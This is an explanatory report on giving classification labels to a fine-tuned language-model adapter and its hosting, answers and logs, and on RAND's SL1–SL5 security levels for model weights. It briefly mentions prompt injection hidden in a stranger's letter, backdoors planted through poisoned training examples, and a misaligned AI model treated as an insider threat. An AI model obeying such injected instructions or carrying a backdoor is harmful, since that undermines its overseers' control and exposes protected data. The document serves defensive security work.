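If the agency's adapter inherits the classification of its training data, then the machines that run it, the staff who query it and the answers it gives all need compatible labels. The rules for combining and comparing labels are simple enough for software to apply.

A label has two parts, a level such as Secret and a set of compartments. A compartment is a subject area with its own list of members. If each of the agency's 12 case teams, A to L, has a compartment, team A's files are labelled (Secret, {A}). A case worker needs at least a Secret clearance and membership of A to read them. A colleague with a Top Secret clearance who isn't in A can't read them.

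One label is at least as high as another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. So (Top Secret, {A}) is higher than (Secret, {A}), but neither (Secret, {A}) nor (Secret, {B}) is higher than the other. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains how military labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single lowest label that is at least as high as both. That label has the higher of the two levels and every compartment found in either label.

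| Items combined | Label of the result | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| (Secret, {A}) and (Secret, {B}) | (Secret, {A, B}) | People with at least a Secret clearance who are in both A and B |
| (Secret, {A}) and (Top Secret, no compartments) | (Top Secret, {A}) | People with a Top Secret clearance who are in A |
| (Unclassified, no compartments) and (Secret, {A}) | (Secret, {A}) | People with at least a Secret clearance who are in A |

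Each compartment added to an adapter reduces the number of people who may use it, because a user needs access to every compartment. If team A has 30 members, team B has 25 and four people belong to both, only those four may use an adapter trained on both teams' files. An adapter trained on all 12 teams' files might have no permitted users. The agency is therefore better off with one adapter per team, even though a single adapter would have more data to learn from.

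### Four matching rules

The rules below use ≥ for "at least as high as" and ∨ for combining two labels.

| Rule | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Training | model ≥ base model ∨ all training data |
| Hosting | compute ≥ model ∨ prompt |
| Answers | answer = model ∨ prompt, until a qualified person lowers it |
| Readers | user's clearance ≥ answer |

The rule for readers dates back to at least 1972, when Air Force working notes by Schell, Downey and Popek required a user's clearance to be at least as high as the information's classification.

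The prompt includes everything the model reads to produce an answer, such as the system prompt, the conversation so far and any passages that search software has added. Suppose a case worker pastes a Top Secret memo with no compartments into a conversation with team A's adapter. The next answer and every later one in that conversation start at (Top Secret, {A}), because the memo stays in the prompt. If the agency's cluster is approved only for Secret work, the hosting rule forbids the request.

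NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint advice with agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends generally giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input data. If "input data" means the prompt, this isn't strict enough. A case worker could type an unclassified question, such as who met a certain supplier in March, and get a Secret answer from the adapter's weights.

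The rule for answers sets only their starting level. If someone asks the adapter to correct the grammar of a public notice, the corrected notice starts at (Secret, {A}), but a classifier can read that one page and clear it for release.

### Bell and LaPadula's rules for secrecy

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked at MITRE, a US research organisation, on a project to build a computer that could safely hold military secrets at several classification levels. Their paper *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) describes a general mathematical model of such a machine, made up of subjects, which are programs acting for users, and objects, such as files.

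A subject may read an object only if the subject's label is at least as high as the object's. This is the readers' rule again, usually called "no read up", and it isn't enough on its own. Suppose a case worker runs a document converter that contains hidden hostile code. The converter runs on her behalf, so it may read Secret files, and it could then copy them into a folder that anyone can open.

Another rule, the *-property ("star property"), prevents this. If a subject can read one object and write to another at the same time, the second object's label must be at least as high as the first's. Portland State University (2008) quotes this rule from the 1976 version of the model, with the slogan "No write down". The converter can still read the Secret files but can write only to places labeled Secret or higher.

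The rules for training and for answers both follow from the *-property. A training job reads the base model and the case files while it writes the adapter, so the adapter's label must be at least as high as both of theirs. The serving process reads the adapter and a prompt while it writes an answer, so the answer's label must be at least as high as those of the adapter and the prompt.

Comparing every pair of open files would take a lot of work, so the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) gives each subject a single current label. The subject may read objects at or below that label, read and write objects exactly at it, and append to objects at or above it without reading them. The agency's serving process can append to its logs but not read them, so the logs can safely have a higher label than the process.

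Under these rules, a shared serving program that has loaded all 12 teams' adapters has read objects in 12 compartments, so everything it writes gets the label (Secret, {A, B, …, L}). Hardly any case worker could then read the answer to her own question. The agency could avoid this by running a separate process for each team.

The agency could also declare the program trustworthy. Bell allows "trusted subjects" that the *-property doesn't bind, but only after somebody demonstrates that they won't leak information in the way the rule is meant to prevent. That might be feasible for the few hundred lines of code that match each request to one adapter, but nobody can demonstrate what the language model itself will write for every possible prompt. The agency therefore shouldn't rely on a model to decide which parts of a Secret answer an uncleared person may see.

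### Biba's rules for integrity

Secrecy labels don't prevent tampering, and the "no write down" rule allows a low-level subject to write to a higher-level object. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), by Kenneth Biba, gives the example of a database of road routes between US states. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but the military would depend on it to move supplies in an emergency. No single security level can let everyone read the database while preventing anyone from changing it.

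Anyone can download the agency's base model, so its secrecy label is Unclassified, but all 12 teams depend on the agency's copy being genuine.

Biba's solution was to give every subject and object an integrity level as well, based on the damage that unauthorised changes could do. He suggested reusing the names Confidential, Secret and Top Secret for integrity, but low, medium and high are less confusing. Under his "strict integrity" policy, which reverses the secrecy rules, a subject may read only objects whose integrity is at least as high as its own. It may change objects, and start or signal other subjects, only if their integrity is no higher than its own.

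They guarantee that information can't move from a less trusted object to a more trusted one, however many programs it passes through. Suppose a converter turns a stranger's letter into a training example, and a training job then uses it to make an adapter. Each program's integrity is no higher than that of the file it reads, and each file's integrity is no higher than that of the program that wrote it:

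adapter ≤ training job ≤ training example ≤ converter ≤ letter.

If the letter has low integrity, a sensible starting assumption is that the adapter does too, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Strict integrity, though, would make the agency's service useless if applied literally. A high-integrity serving process couldn't read letters from strangers, which many case files contain. MITRE describes three looser policies.

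| Policy | What happens when a program tries to read something less trusted | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The system refuses | Many files become unreadable |
| Low-water mark | The program's integrity drops to that of the file | The program may lose write access it needs, and gets it back only by restarting |
| Ring | The program reads the file and keeps its own integrity level | The program has to check for itself that what it read is sound |
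| Low-water mark, audit only | The system records the drop but blocks nothing | Staff find out about corruption only afterwards |

Biba considered strict integrity the best choice for the computer he was working on, and he thought the ring policy was a workable alternative where strict rules were too cumbersome. He disliked the low-water mark because a program could disable itself partway through a task.

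That drawback matters less for an AI agent, which the agency can restart in seconds. A stranger's letter may contain hidden instructions, so it is probably right to revoke an agent's permission to start training jobs after it reads one. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) applies integrity labels to language-model systems in general. According to the paper, text is both data and instructions for these systems, so its integrity label has to reflect whether the content is correct and what the text could make the system do.

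The ring policy is enough for the serving process, which reads letters but can't write to the registry. The training pipeline could follow strict integrity except for the agency's release program, which would read a new adapter at low integrity and write it to the registry at high integrity once two people have approved the test results. The program would be the integrity equivalent of one of Bell's trusted subjects, which is another reason to keep it small and guard it closely.

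### Where secrecy and integrity pull apart

MITRE combines the secrecy and strict integrity rules into one test, which allows information to move from x to y only if y's secrecy label is at least as high as x's and y's integrity label is no higher than x's.

| Flow | Secrecy test | Integrity test | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's letter into a Secret training set with low integrity | Passes | Passes | Yes |
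| Stranger's letter into the live adapter | Passes | Fails | No |
| Live adapter to a public website | Fails | Passes | No |
| Signed public base model into the Secret registry | Passes | Passes | Yes |

An organisation that checked only secrecy would let a stranger's letter alter the live adapter, because moving a file from a low secrecy label to a higher one looks safe.

*LLM Censorship* (2023) gives each model a single security level, which serves as its clearance when it acts and its classification when others use it. The paper's rules let a subject prompt objects only at its own level or above, and update objects only at its own level or below. Like Biba's integrity rules, they could stop an untrusted source from controlling a trusted model but wouldn't keep a Secret file from someone at a lower level. A system that needs both integrity and confidentiality has to store two labels for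 each model.

MITRE concludes that secrecy levels should stay the same or rise as you move down a file system, while integrity levels should stay the same or fall. A folder needs at least as much integrity as anything inside it, because someone who can rename the folder can put another in its place. Similarly, the agency's registry has an index that matches names such as "team-A-live" to files. Anyone who can edit the index can swap adapters without changing either file, so the index needs as much protection from changes as the most important adapter it lists.

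### The agency's possible mismatches

For example, team A's adapter might be labeled (Secret, {A}) and the base model Unclassified. There might be two clusters, one approved for Secret work in all 12 compartments and the other only for unclassified work.

| Situation | Does it break a rule? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's adapter on the unclassified cluster | Yes, hosting | Administrators and other users without clearance may be able to read the adapter |
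| Public base model on the Secret cluster | No | It uses scarce GPUs, and its results are hard to move out |
| Secret prompt to the public model on the Secret cluster | No | The answer is Secret but the model's label doesn't change |
| Secret prompt to the same model on the unclassified cluster | Yes, hosting | The case text leaks, although the model contains no secrets |
| Unclassified prompt from an uncleared person to team A's adapter | Yes, readers | The answer may reveal case files |
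| Logs, caches or checkpoints with too low a label | Yes, hosting or training | Secrets stay behind in places that nobody guards |

To repair the first mismatch, staff have to move the adapter off the unclassified cluster, find the copies left in each machine's disk cache, crash dumps and backups, and assume that someone may have taken one. The US government calls such an accident "spillage", and the White House's June 2026 memorandum includes data spillage in its definition of AI incident response. NSA recommends overwriting the data, erasing the storage blocks or destroying the encryption key before anyone reuses the drives. The adapter's file could have stayed safely on the unclassified cluster if it had been encrypted with the key kept elsewhere, but nobody could have run it there without decrypting it.

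The agency is allowed to run a public model on a restricted cluster, and does so every day. Taking a result off the cluster is harder. Suppose an engineer uses the Secret cluster to fine-tune the base model on published court rulings. Under the training rule, the new adapter is Unclassified. But if the job could also have opened Secret files, nobody can confirm that it didn't by inspecting the adapter's 207 million parameters. Retraining the adapter on the unclassified cluster is probably quicker than arguing over whether the first one can be released.

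A Secret prompt to an unclassified model is harmless on an approved machine as long as the model doesn't learn from it. ISOO distinguishes "open" AI systems, which may update themselves as people use them, from "closed" ones, which stay the same until a developer or administrator changes them. A third type takes in new information from outside but doesn't pass on what users enter. ISOO doesn't connect these types to labels, but the connection follows from the training rule. If a model updates its weights from prompts, one Secret prompt makes it a Secret model, and every uncleared user loses access. The agency should therefore turn off learning from prompts, or treat it as a training job that somebody has to approve.

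Leftovers are the easiest mismatch to overlook, because software often labels a storage location once and never checks again.

| Leftover | Correct label | How it could end up too low |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of prompts and answers | The answer's label | All teams share one log store, labelled when somebody installed it |
| Key-value cache | Model ∨ prompt | The server reuses one person's cached text for a user from another team |
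| Checkpoints | Everything the job has read so far | A job starts on public data and an engineer adds Secret files later |
| Training metrics | The training data's label | Engineers assume that a list of numbers is harmless |
| Crash dumps | Everything in the program's memory | The operating system saves them to a shared folder |

The scheduler could prevent most of these errors by working out a job's label from its inputs before the job starts, and giving the same label to everything the job writes. If someone tried to add a file with a higher label during the run, the scheduler would reject it. This depends on knowing where every input came from. NSA advises organisations to track the data used to train each model's ancestors, since a variant of a variant may depend on a dataset that nobody on the current team has seen.

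### What a model contains and what it can do

All the labels so far describe what someone could learn from a model, not what they could do with it. A leading model trained only on public web pages has an Unclassified content label, yet it may be able to find and exploit security flaws, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Someone who stole its weights wouldn't learn any government secrets but could use the model to break into a hospital's computers.

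Such a model needs a capability label too, based on the harm that someone could do with an unrestricted copy.

| Model | Content label | Capability label |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's public base model | Unclassified | Low, since anyone can already download it |
| Team A's adapter | (Secret, {A}) | Low |
| Leading closed model trained on public data | Unclassified | High |
| The same closed model, fine-tuned on Secret reports | Secret | High |

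The training rule can't produce a capability label, because a model may have a capability that appears in none of its training documents. Software can calculate content labels from the training data, but developers have to test for capabilities, and test again when they fine-tune the model or give it new tools. A capability label can also fall without any change to the model, for example if somebody publishes an equally capable model.

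A capability label should limit who can read a model's weights, remove its safeguards or use its dangerous functions. A Top Secret clearance isn't a good test for this access, because it reflects whether a person can keep secrets, not whether her job involves looking for security flaws. Unlike a content label, a capability label shouldn't carry over to the model's answers, because a summary of a public report isn't dangerous just because a powerful model wrote it.

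The US Army's TRACLM is a language model fine-tuned on Army subjects. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) explains that the developers used only public, unclassified data, so they thought the model very unlikely to produce classified material. They noted that it might still combine harmless facts into something classified, and invited other researchers to measure that risk. The risk belongs under the model's content label, which covers what the model might reveal. A capability label would depend on different tests, such as whether TRACLM could help someone plan an attack.

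The agency can give its adapters a low capability label and concentrate on content. But how strongly a frontier developer must protect its weights depends mainly on their capability.

### Levels in practice

The US Defense Department approves commercial cloud services at numbered impact levels. These levels are limits on compute, so they go on the left-hand side of the hosting rule.

| Impact level | Information the service may hold |
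|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other material that isn't critical |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Information classified up to Secret |

This scheme doesn't cover Top Secret work. Impact levels don't cover compartments either, so the agency would have to check separately whether a cluster approved at level 6 may hold team A's files.

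Much of what a civilian agency would want to put into a model is controlled unclassified information, which a law or policy protects even though it isn't classified. ISOO (2026) published two notices on this information in September, one on how agencies should run their programmes and the other on waivers. ISOO links consistent protection of this information to the government's use of AI. That link makes sense because software can't apply the hosting rule to an unmarked document.

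Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for Secret and Top Secret work, and the Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 mean that leading models will need GPUs on classified networks. The number of GPUs on those networks isn't public. The White House evidently thought there were too few or they were in the wrong places. Its June memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to draw up a plan for adequate computing across the national security agencies, and suggested that the plan include new high-security AI computing facilities.

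The same memorandum contains something close to an integrity rule. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract can make such a change unlawful, but the government would also have to control the registry and the signing key to make it impossible.

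NATO has four classifications: Cosmic Top Secret, Secret, Confidential and Restricted. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) uses them as background for a proposed company system in which clearance levels control access to a language model. The US has no classification called Restricted, so an alliance that pooled training data would first have to agree on a table of equivalents. Where a level has no exact match, using the next higher level is safer.

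Companies commonly use three or four tiers, such as Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. They seldom have formal compartments, but customer names can serve as compartments. If a hosting company fine-tuned one model on the private data of customers X and Y, the model's label would be (Confidential, {X, Y}), and neither customer should be able to use it. The company's own support staff might be the only people with access to both customers' data, and so the only people allowed to use the model.

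### Separate clusters or one that changes level

The simplest way to satisfy the hosting rule is to buy a cluster for each level, but many of the GPUs will be idle. Suppose the agency needs 24 GPUs for Secret work during the day and another department needs 24 for public research at night. Separate clusters would require 48 GPUs, and the extra 24 would cost $1,728 a day at $3 per GPU-hour.

One cluster could serve both if staff wiped it morning and evening. If each changeover took half an hour, the lost time would cost $72 a day, and sharing would still save about $600,000 a year.

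When the machines go from Secret to unclassified each evening, case text or weights may stay behind for the next user. The morning change back to Secret puts integrity at risk, because a researcher's job may have altered the firmware, and wiping memory and disks won't undo that. Two changes a day would add up to 730 a year. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 7%.

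A third design keeps several levels on one machine and relies on the operating system to separate them, which is what Bell, LaPadula and Biba were working towards. Cryptosmith's 2005 *MLS Introduction* judged that such systems had rarely been as secure as their most demanding customers wanted. High development costs and a small market had also kept them out of commercial products. Hardware has changed a great deal since then, but the leaks between GPU partitions and the flaw in NVIDIA's container software suggest that the security problem remains.

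The agency could use some of the cluster's idle time without lowering its level. Public models and data may move up to a Secret cluster, so the agency's cleared engineers could test new base models there overnight. They would read the results on the cluster and repeat elsewhere any tests whose results they wanted to publish. This wouldn't suit the other department's researchers, because they couldn't see their results until someone had reviewed them, and their code would be running beside Secret files.

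Separate hardware for each level, shared by the compartments within that level, seems the best arrangement, because a mistake between levels exposes files to people without the required clearance, while a mistake between teams A and B exposes them to colleagues who hold it. At the same assumed price, an eight-GPU server reserved for Top Secret work would cost about $210,000 a year. The agency would be unlikely to pay that for ten documents, which is another reason to leave them out of the training set.

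### The complaint of over-classification

Combining labels can raise them but never lower them. Answers from an adapter labelled Secret are also labelled Secret. When staff paste those answers into reports, the reports become Secret too and go into the next training set. After a few years, nearly everything the agency writes could be labelled Secret, including routine text such as grammar corrections. Critics of the US system already complain that officials classify too much, and these rules would speed that up by having software apply the labels.

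Setting labels too high can weaken security as well as inconvenience staff. Staff who can't get a usable answer from the approved system may paste the case file into a public chatbot, which is much worse than a label one level too low. If everything is labelled Secret, people may also stop taking the label seriously.

Keeping the inputs separate is a better remedy than weakening the rules, because the starting labels are usually right given what anyone can verify about a model. If the agency offers the plain base model alongside team A's adapter, a case worker can send her grammar question to the base model. The answer to an unclassified prompt is then unclassified from the start, even on the Secret cluster, as long as the serving process has no access to anything Secret. Retrieval also helps, because each answer gets the label of the passages it used rather than the label of the whole library.

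For the rest, the agency needs people who can lower a label quickly. Suppose the service gives 2,000 answers a day and staff want to release 1% of them at a lower level. At five minutes each, the reviews would take one person an hour and 40 minutes a day. The workload is this small only because most answers never need to leave the team. If staff asked to release a fifth of them, reviews would take more than 33 hours a day, and the agency would need to employ at least five full-time reviewers or train on fewer Secret documents.

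## How much protection a model needs: security levels and their costs

A Secret label determines who may use the agency's adapter, but not how capable an attacker its defences should stop. A few settings will stop most hobbyists, but stopping a foreign intelligence service may require a new building and chips that are not yet on sale. RAND (2024) proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker it defined.

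| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege; multifactor authentication; a log of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers; decryption keys in a key management system; hardware security keys for sensitive access; control over copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights; approval by several people; an insider programme; two independent layers of security |
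| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage; output limits built into hardware; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; no way to recover a lost key; eight independent layers |

Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. RAND generally placed a measure at the level of the weakest attackers who could plausibly carry out the attack it prevents. An organisation that doesn't expect attacks by states can therefore skip the most expensive measures.

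Least privilege first appears at SL1, and the standard for it rises with each level. The zero trust guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has four stages of maturity, and RAND expects a system to advance one stage per level, from "Traditional" at SL1 to "Optimal" at SL4. SL2 does not cover insider threats, so a developer at SL2 could still lose its weights to a disgruntled engineer with permission to read them. The restricted interfaces at SL3 are meant to prevent that.

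The independent layers matter because the higher levels are designed to withstand the failure of some defences. If each layer independently had a 10% chance of failing against a particular attacker, two layers would both fail 1% of the time and four would all fail 0.01% of the time. A single administrator who controlled all four could disable them all, so different people have to run them.

An organisation can't make up for a gap in one place, such as a forgotten copy of the weights, by spending more in another.

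The level a model needs depends on how much harm a thief could do with it and who would want to steal it. Both require difficult judgements, so the level can't simply be looked up on the scale.

### From a scale to a list of controls

RAND described its 2024 levels as rough benchmarks for security teams, not a standard for auditors. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but had minor disagreements about the details of SL3. In August 2026, RAND published 262 controls that describe SL3 in much more detail. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's catalogue of safeguards, and they address 31 attack vectors it considers highly feasible.

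Organisations can introduce the controls in stages, which RAND expects to take up to a year. Even over a full year, an organisation starting from nothing would have to finish about one control every working day, but most companies will already have many of them. The timetable is an estimate that no organisation has yet tested.

NIST is also adapting its catalogue for AI through overlays, which add to or change a standard list of controls to suit one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* covers five uses, including fine-tuning models, running AI agents and developing AI. Until 20 October 2026, the project's name referred to "Securing AI Systems". NIST changed it because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Existing documents keep their old wording.

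The overlays are unfinished. In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will break down. It planned to publish full drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June and finish the series in 2027. When NIST renamed the project in October, the project page still listed the January outline as the latest text.

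The outline's entry on least privilege covers "users, services, models, and pipelines", so it treats software as a principal, too. NIST suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents their own identities, and restricting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. It also expects the necessary permissions to change over a model's life. The agency's permission table already follows this advice.

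Another entry, on preventing leaks, suggests testing whether an attacker could plant data that later helps them extract other training data. This test would be a useful addition to the agency's own.

The agency can't rely on this outline alone, however. Most of the advice is for organisations to "consider", and it assumes they already have NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems in place. A system that holds Secret files would probably need a stricter starting point. The agency's summariser is also a generative model, a type that a later volume is meant to cover.

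Neither project deals fully with the building and the hardware. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July, compares AI data centres with older supercomputing centres to find security gaps. Public comments closed on 25 September. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* identifies a gap that software controls can't fill: except at classified sites, current standards rarely include enough protection against leaking electronic signals.

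These efforts are starting to align. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) includes talks on RAND's SL3 controls, a draft SL5 standard and NIST's own framework for data centres. The SL3 controls, the SL5 draft and the overlays all build on the same catalogue, so an organisation that has adopted one can check fairly easily what another would add.

### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI developers. It describes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with a budget of up to $1 billion, several years to work, and expertise years ahead of anything public.

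The draft is mainly for developers close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to get more value from using its model internally than from selling access to it, so an isolated network would hurt its business less. They want developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and then able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

The model's weights would sit in "weight enclaves", small protected areas inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Training, fine-tuning, answering prompts and studying the model's internals would happen inside an enclave if they needed direct access to the weights. Only tested and signed code could run there. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection would hold even if every other defence failed.

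Anything too large for that connection would have to leave on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites constantly exchange updates. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites might manage with one delivery of drives a day, but list this as an open question.

The draft also points out a weakness in approving operations one at a time. An attacker could get weights out by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Least privilege doesn't catch this if the system checks each request separately. The draft suggests chips that verify the order of a program's tasks, or a small set of bundled operations checked both alone and in combination.

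Today's chips don't meet the draft's requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the server's processor to keep their memory private, and chipmakers don't claim to stop physical attacks like those TEE.fail demonstrated. New security features take years to design into a chip, so developers have to ask for them early.

Only staff at the highest of five sensitivity levels could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two people would always have to be present. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company could, without a government's help, vet people well enough to keep out a foreign state's spies. They also admit that nobody can reliably detect poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker. They count a misaligned AI model as an insider threat, but this version has no measures specifically against one.

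In 2024, RAND stated that SL5 wasn't achievable yet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claims that developers can now build SL5 sites with proven technology, including links that physically carry data in only one direction. The two claims can be reconciled in part because the newer one covers sites that only run finished models, where software can be small and change rarely. A research site, where engineers write new code every day, is much harder to secure. The newer claim also concerns a proposed design, so a good test would be to build one and pay a very capable team to attack it.

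### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

Many developers publish voluntary frameworks that call for stronger security as models become more capable. RAND observed in 2024 that these often named the attackers a model should withstand but didn't yet include concrete plans for stopping them. The controls Anthropic announced in May 2025 partly filled that gap. They were mainly meant to stop non-state attackers, so SL3 is the closest match on RAND's scale, although Anthropic's ASL numbers are a separate system.

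OpenAI also strengthened its security after the Hugging Face break-in, but the changes don't commit it to a particular security level. Neither company named an outside test of the new controls in its announcement.

The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others. That is a sign of interest, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole document. Their help doesn't commit their employers to SL5. The draft would also let each developer decide which models are capable enough to need SL5, and a developer can change a voluntary commitment at any time.

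Outsiders don't yet have an agreed way to check any of this. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. They ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier attack testing second for value for money. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, and the need for outside testing seems clear enough without the ranking.

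A developer could make some of its security claims easier to check without helping attackers much. For example, it could publish how many people can read its best model's weights and whether an outside team with inside knowledge recently tried and failed to copy them.

### Whether to start on SL5 now

People who want to start strengthening security now argue mainly that secure buildings, new chips and a trustworthy vetting programme all take years to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* cites predictions of artificial general intelligence within one to three years. A developer that waited until its model was dangerous would have to run it for years without adequate protection.

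They also think the threat is easy to underestimate, because a state that has already paid for a hacking tool can reuse it on another target for very little. The tool's development cost is therefore a poor guide to how often the state will attack.

Strong security is worth less to a developer than to the public because the developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose that moving from SL3 to SL4 would cut the chance of theft from 10% to 2% a year, and that a theft would cost the developer $200 million, roughly the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. The move would save the developer an average of $16 million a year. If the thief would also do $10 billion of damage to other people, the move would save those people an average of $800 million a year. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a developer that counted only its own losses would spend far too little on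 security. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose public money for measures that companies can't justify commercially.

The most common objection is that SL5 would slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a matching scale in their study of protecting know-how, and its highest level includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. Their experts agreed that strict security might be needed and would be very costly, but disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth it.

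Responding to an alarm also costs money. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that isolating a suspicious system wastes computing time. At $3 per GPU-hour, pausing 10,000 GPUs for a day would cost $720,000, which would tempt managers to let a suspicious job run. The foundation adds that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre.

Much of this cost comes from putting SL5 into effect rather than preparing for it. Researchers can work as usual while others design a building or negotiate with a chip maker. Preparing could still waste money if the threat or the technology changes before the preparations are used.

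Some experts RAND interviewed thought no system could seriously hinder the best state operations, while others thought SL3 would be enough against everyone. If either group is right, SL5 isn't worth building. Even if the first group is right, SL4 would still be useful because it would force a state to use up one of its few top-priority operations.

Another objection to protecting a model is that competitors can gain its value without stealing it. They can distil it through its public service, hire its engineers or wait for an open model that is nearly as good. Stolen weights also go out of date. According to figures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods and bigger training runs together multiply the effective computing power behind leading models by about 15 each year, so a stolen model could be far behind the leaders within a year. Stolen know-how stays useful for longer because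 a thief can use it to train successive models.

The weights still need protection. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to exploit know-how. An attacker might want only a few months with a model that can find security flaws. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a company that wants to protect its methods has to protect its weights first. It can use different levels for the two. In their example, a company chooses the fourth level for weights and the second for know-how because it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

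Several facts could change people's minds, and most of them are possible to find out.

| What someone could find out | Result that would favour SL5 | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| How far open models lag on dangerous tasks | Several years | A few months |
| What distillation passes on | Imitations lack the dangerous abilities | Imitations have most of them |
| Whether a pilot SL5 site withstands a team with state-level tools | The team fails | The team gets in repeatedly |
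| How much a pilot enclave slows researchers | Slightly | It halves their output |
| How states actually acquire AI capabilities | By stealing weights | By hiring people and querying public services |

How much protection a model needs probably depends most on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If an open model will have the same abilities in three months, perfect security restricts access to them for only three months.

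On the present evidence, it makes sense for the few frontier developers to start now on the measures that take longest, especially chips and vetting, and to reach SL3 in the meantime. SL3 is useful whoever is right about SL5. Making researchers work in isolated rooms today would be much harder to justify until somebody has measured the cost and shown that the rooms keep out state attackers.

### A level for the agency

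The agency's adapter needs about as much protection as the case files it was trained on. If it were less protected, it would become the easiest way to learn what the files contain. Protecting it more than the files would add little, because a thief would take the files instead.

SL2 doesn't protect against bribery, which the people and companies in those files might try, so the agency should aim for SL3. It should begin with the basics from SL1 and SL2, then add the SL3 measures that best protect a small file: a reviewed service in place of direct access, approval by two people, and an insider programme. One machine-learning engineer can't do all this, and SL2 already calls for qualified security staff available at all times, so the agency would need to share a security team with other departments.

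Upload limits help protect models that take up terabytes, but they would do little for the agency's small adapter. Confidential computing is an SL4 measure, but the agency should adopt it before reaching that level if it rents GPUs. The levels address theft, so the agency has to add signing and write controls itself to guard both the base model and the adapter against tampering.

SL5 would be excessive because no state is likely to spend $1 billion to steal 5,000 case documents. Under the draft standard, it would also require case workers to use the model inside a guarded facility instead of at their desks. If one team investigated a foreign intelligence service, the agency could move that team's files and adapter to an SL4 system and leave the other 11 teams at SL3.
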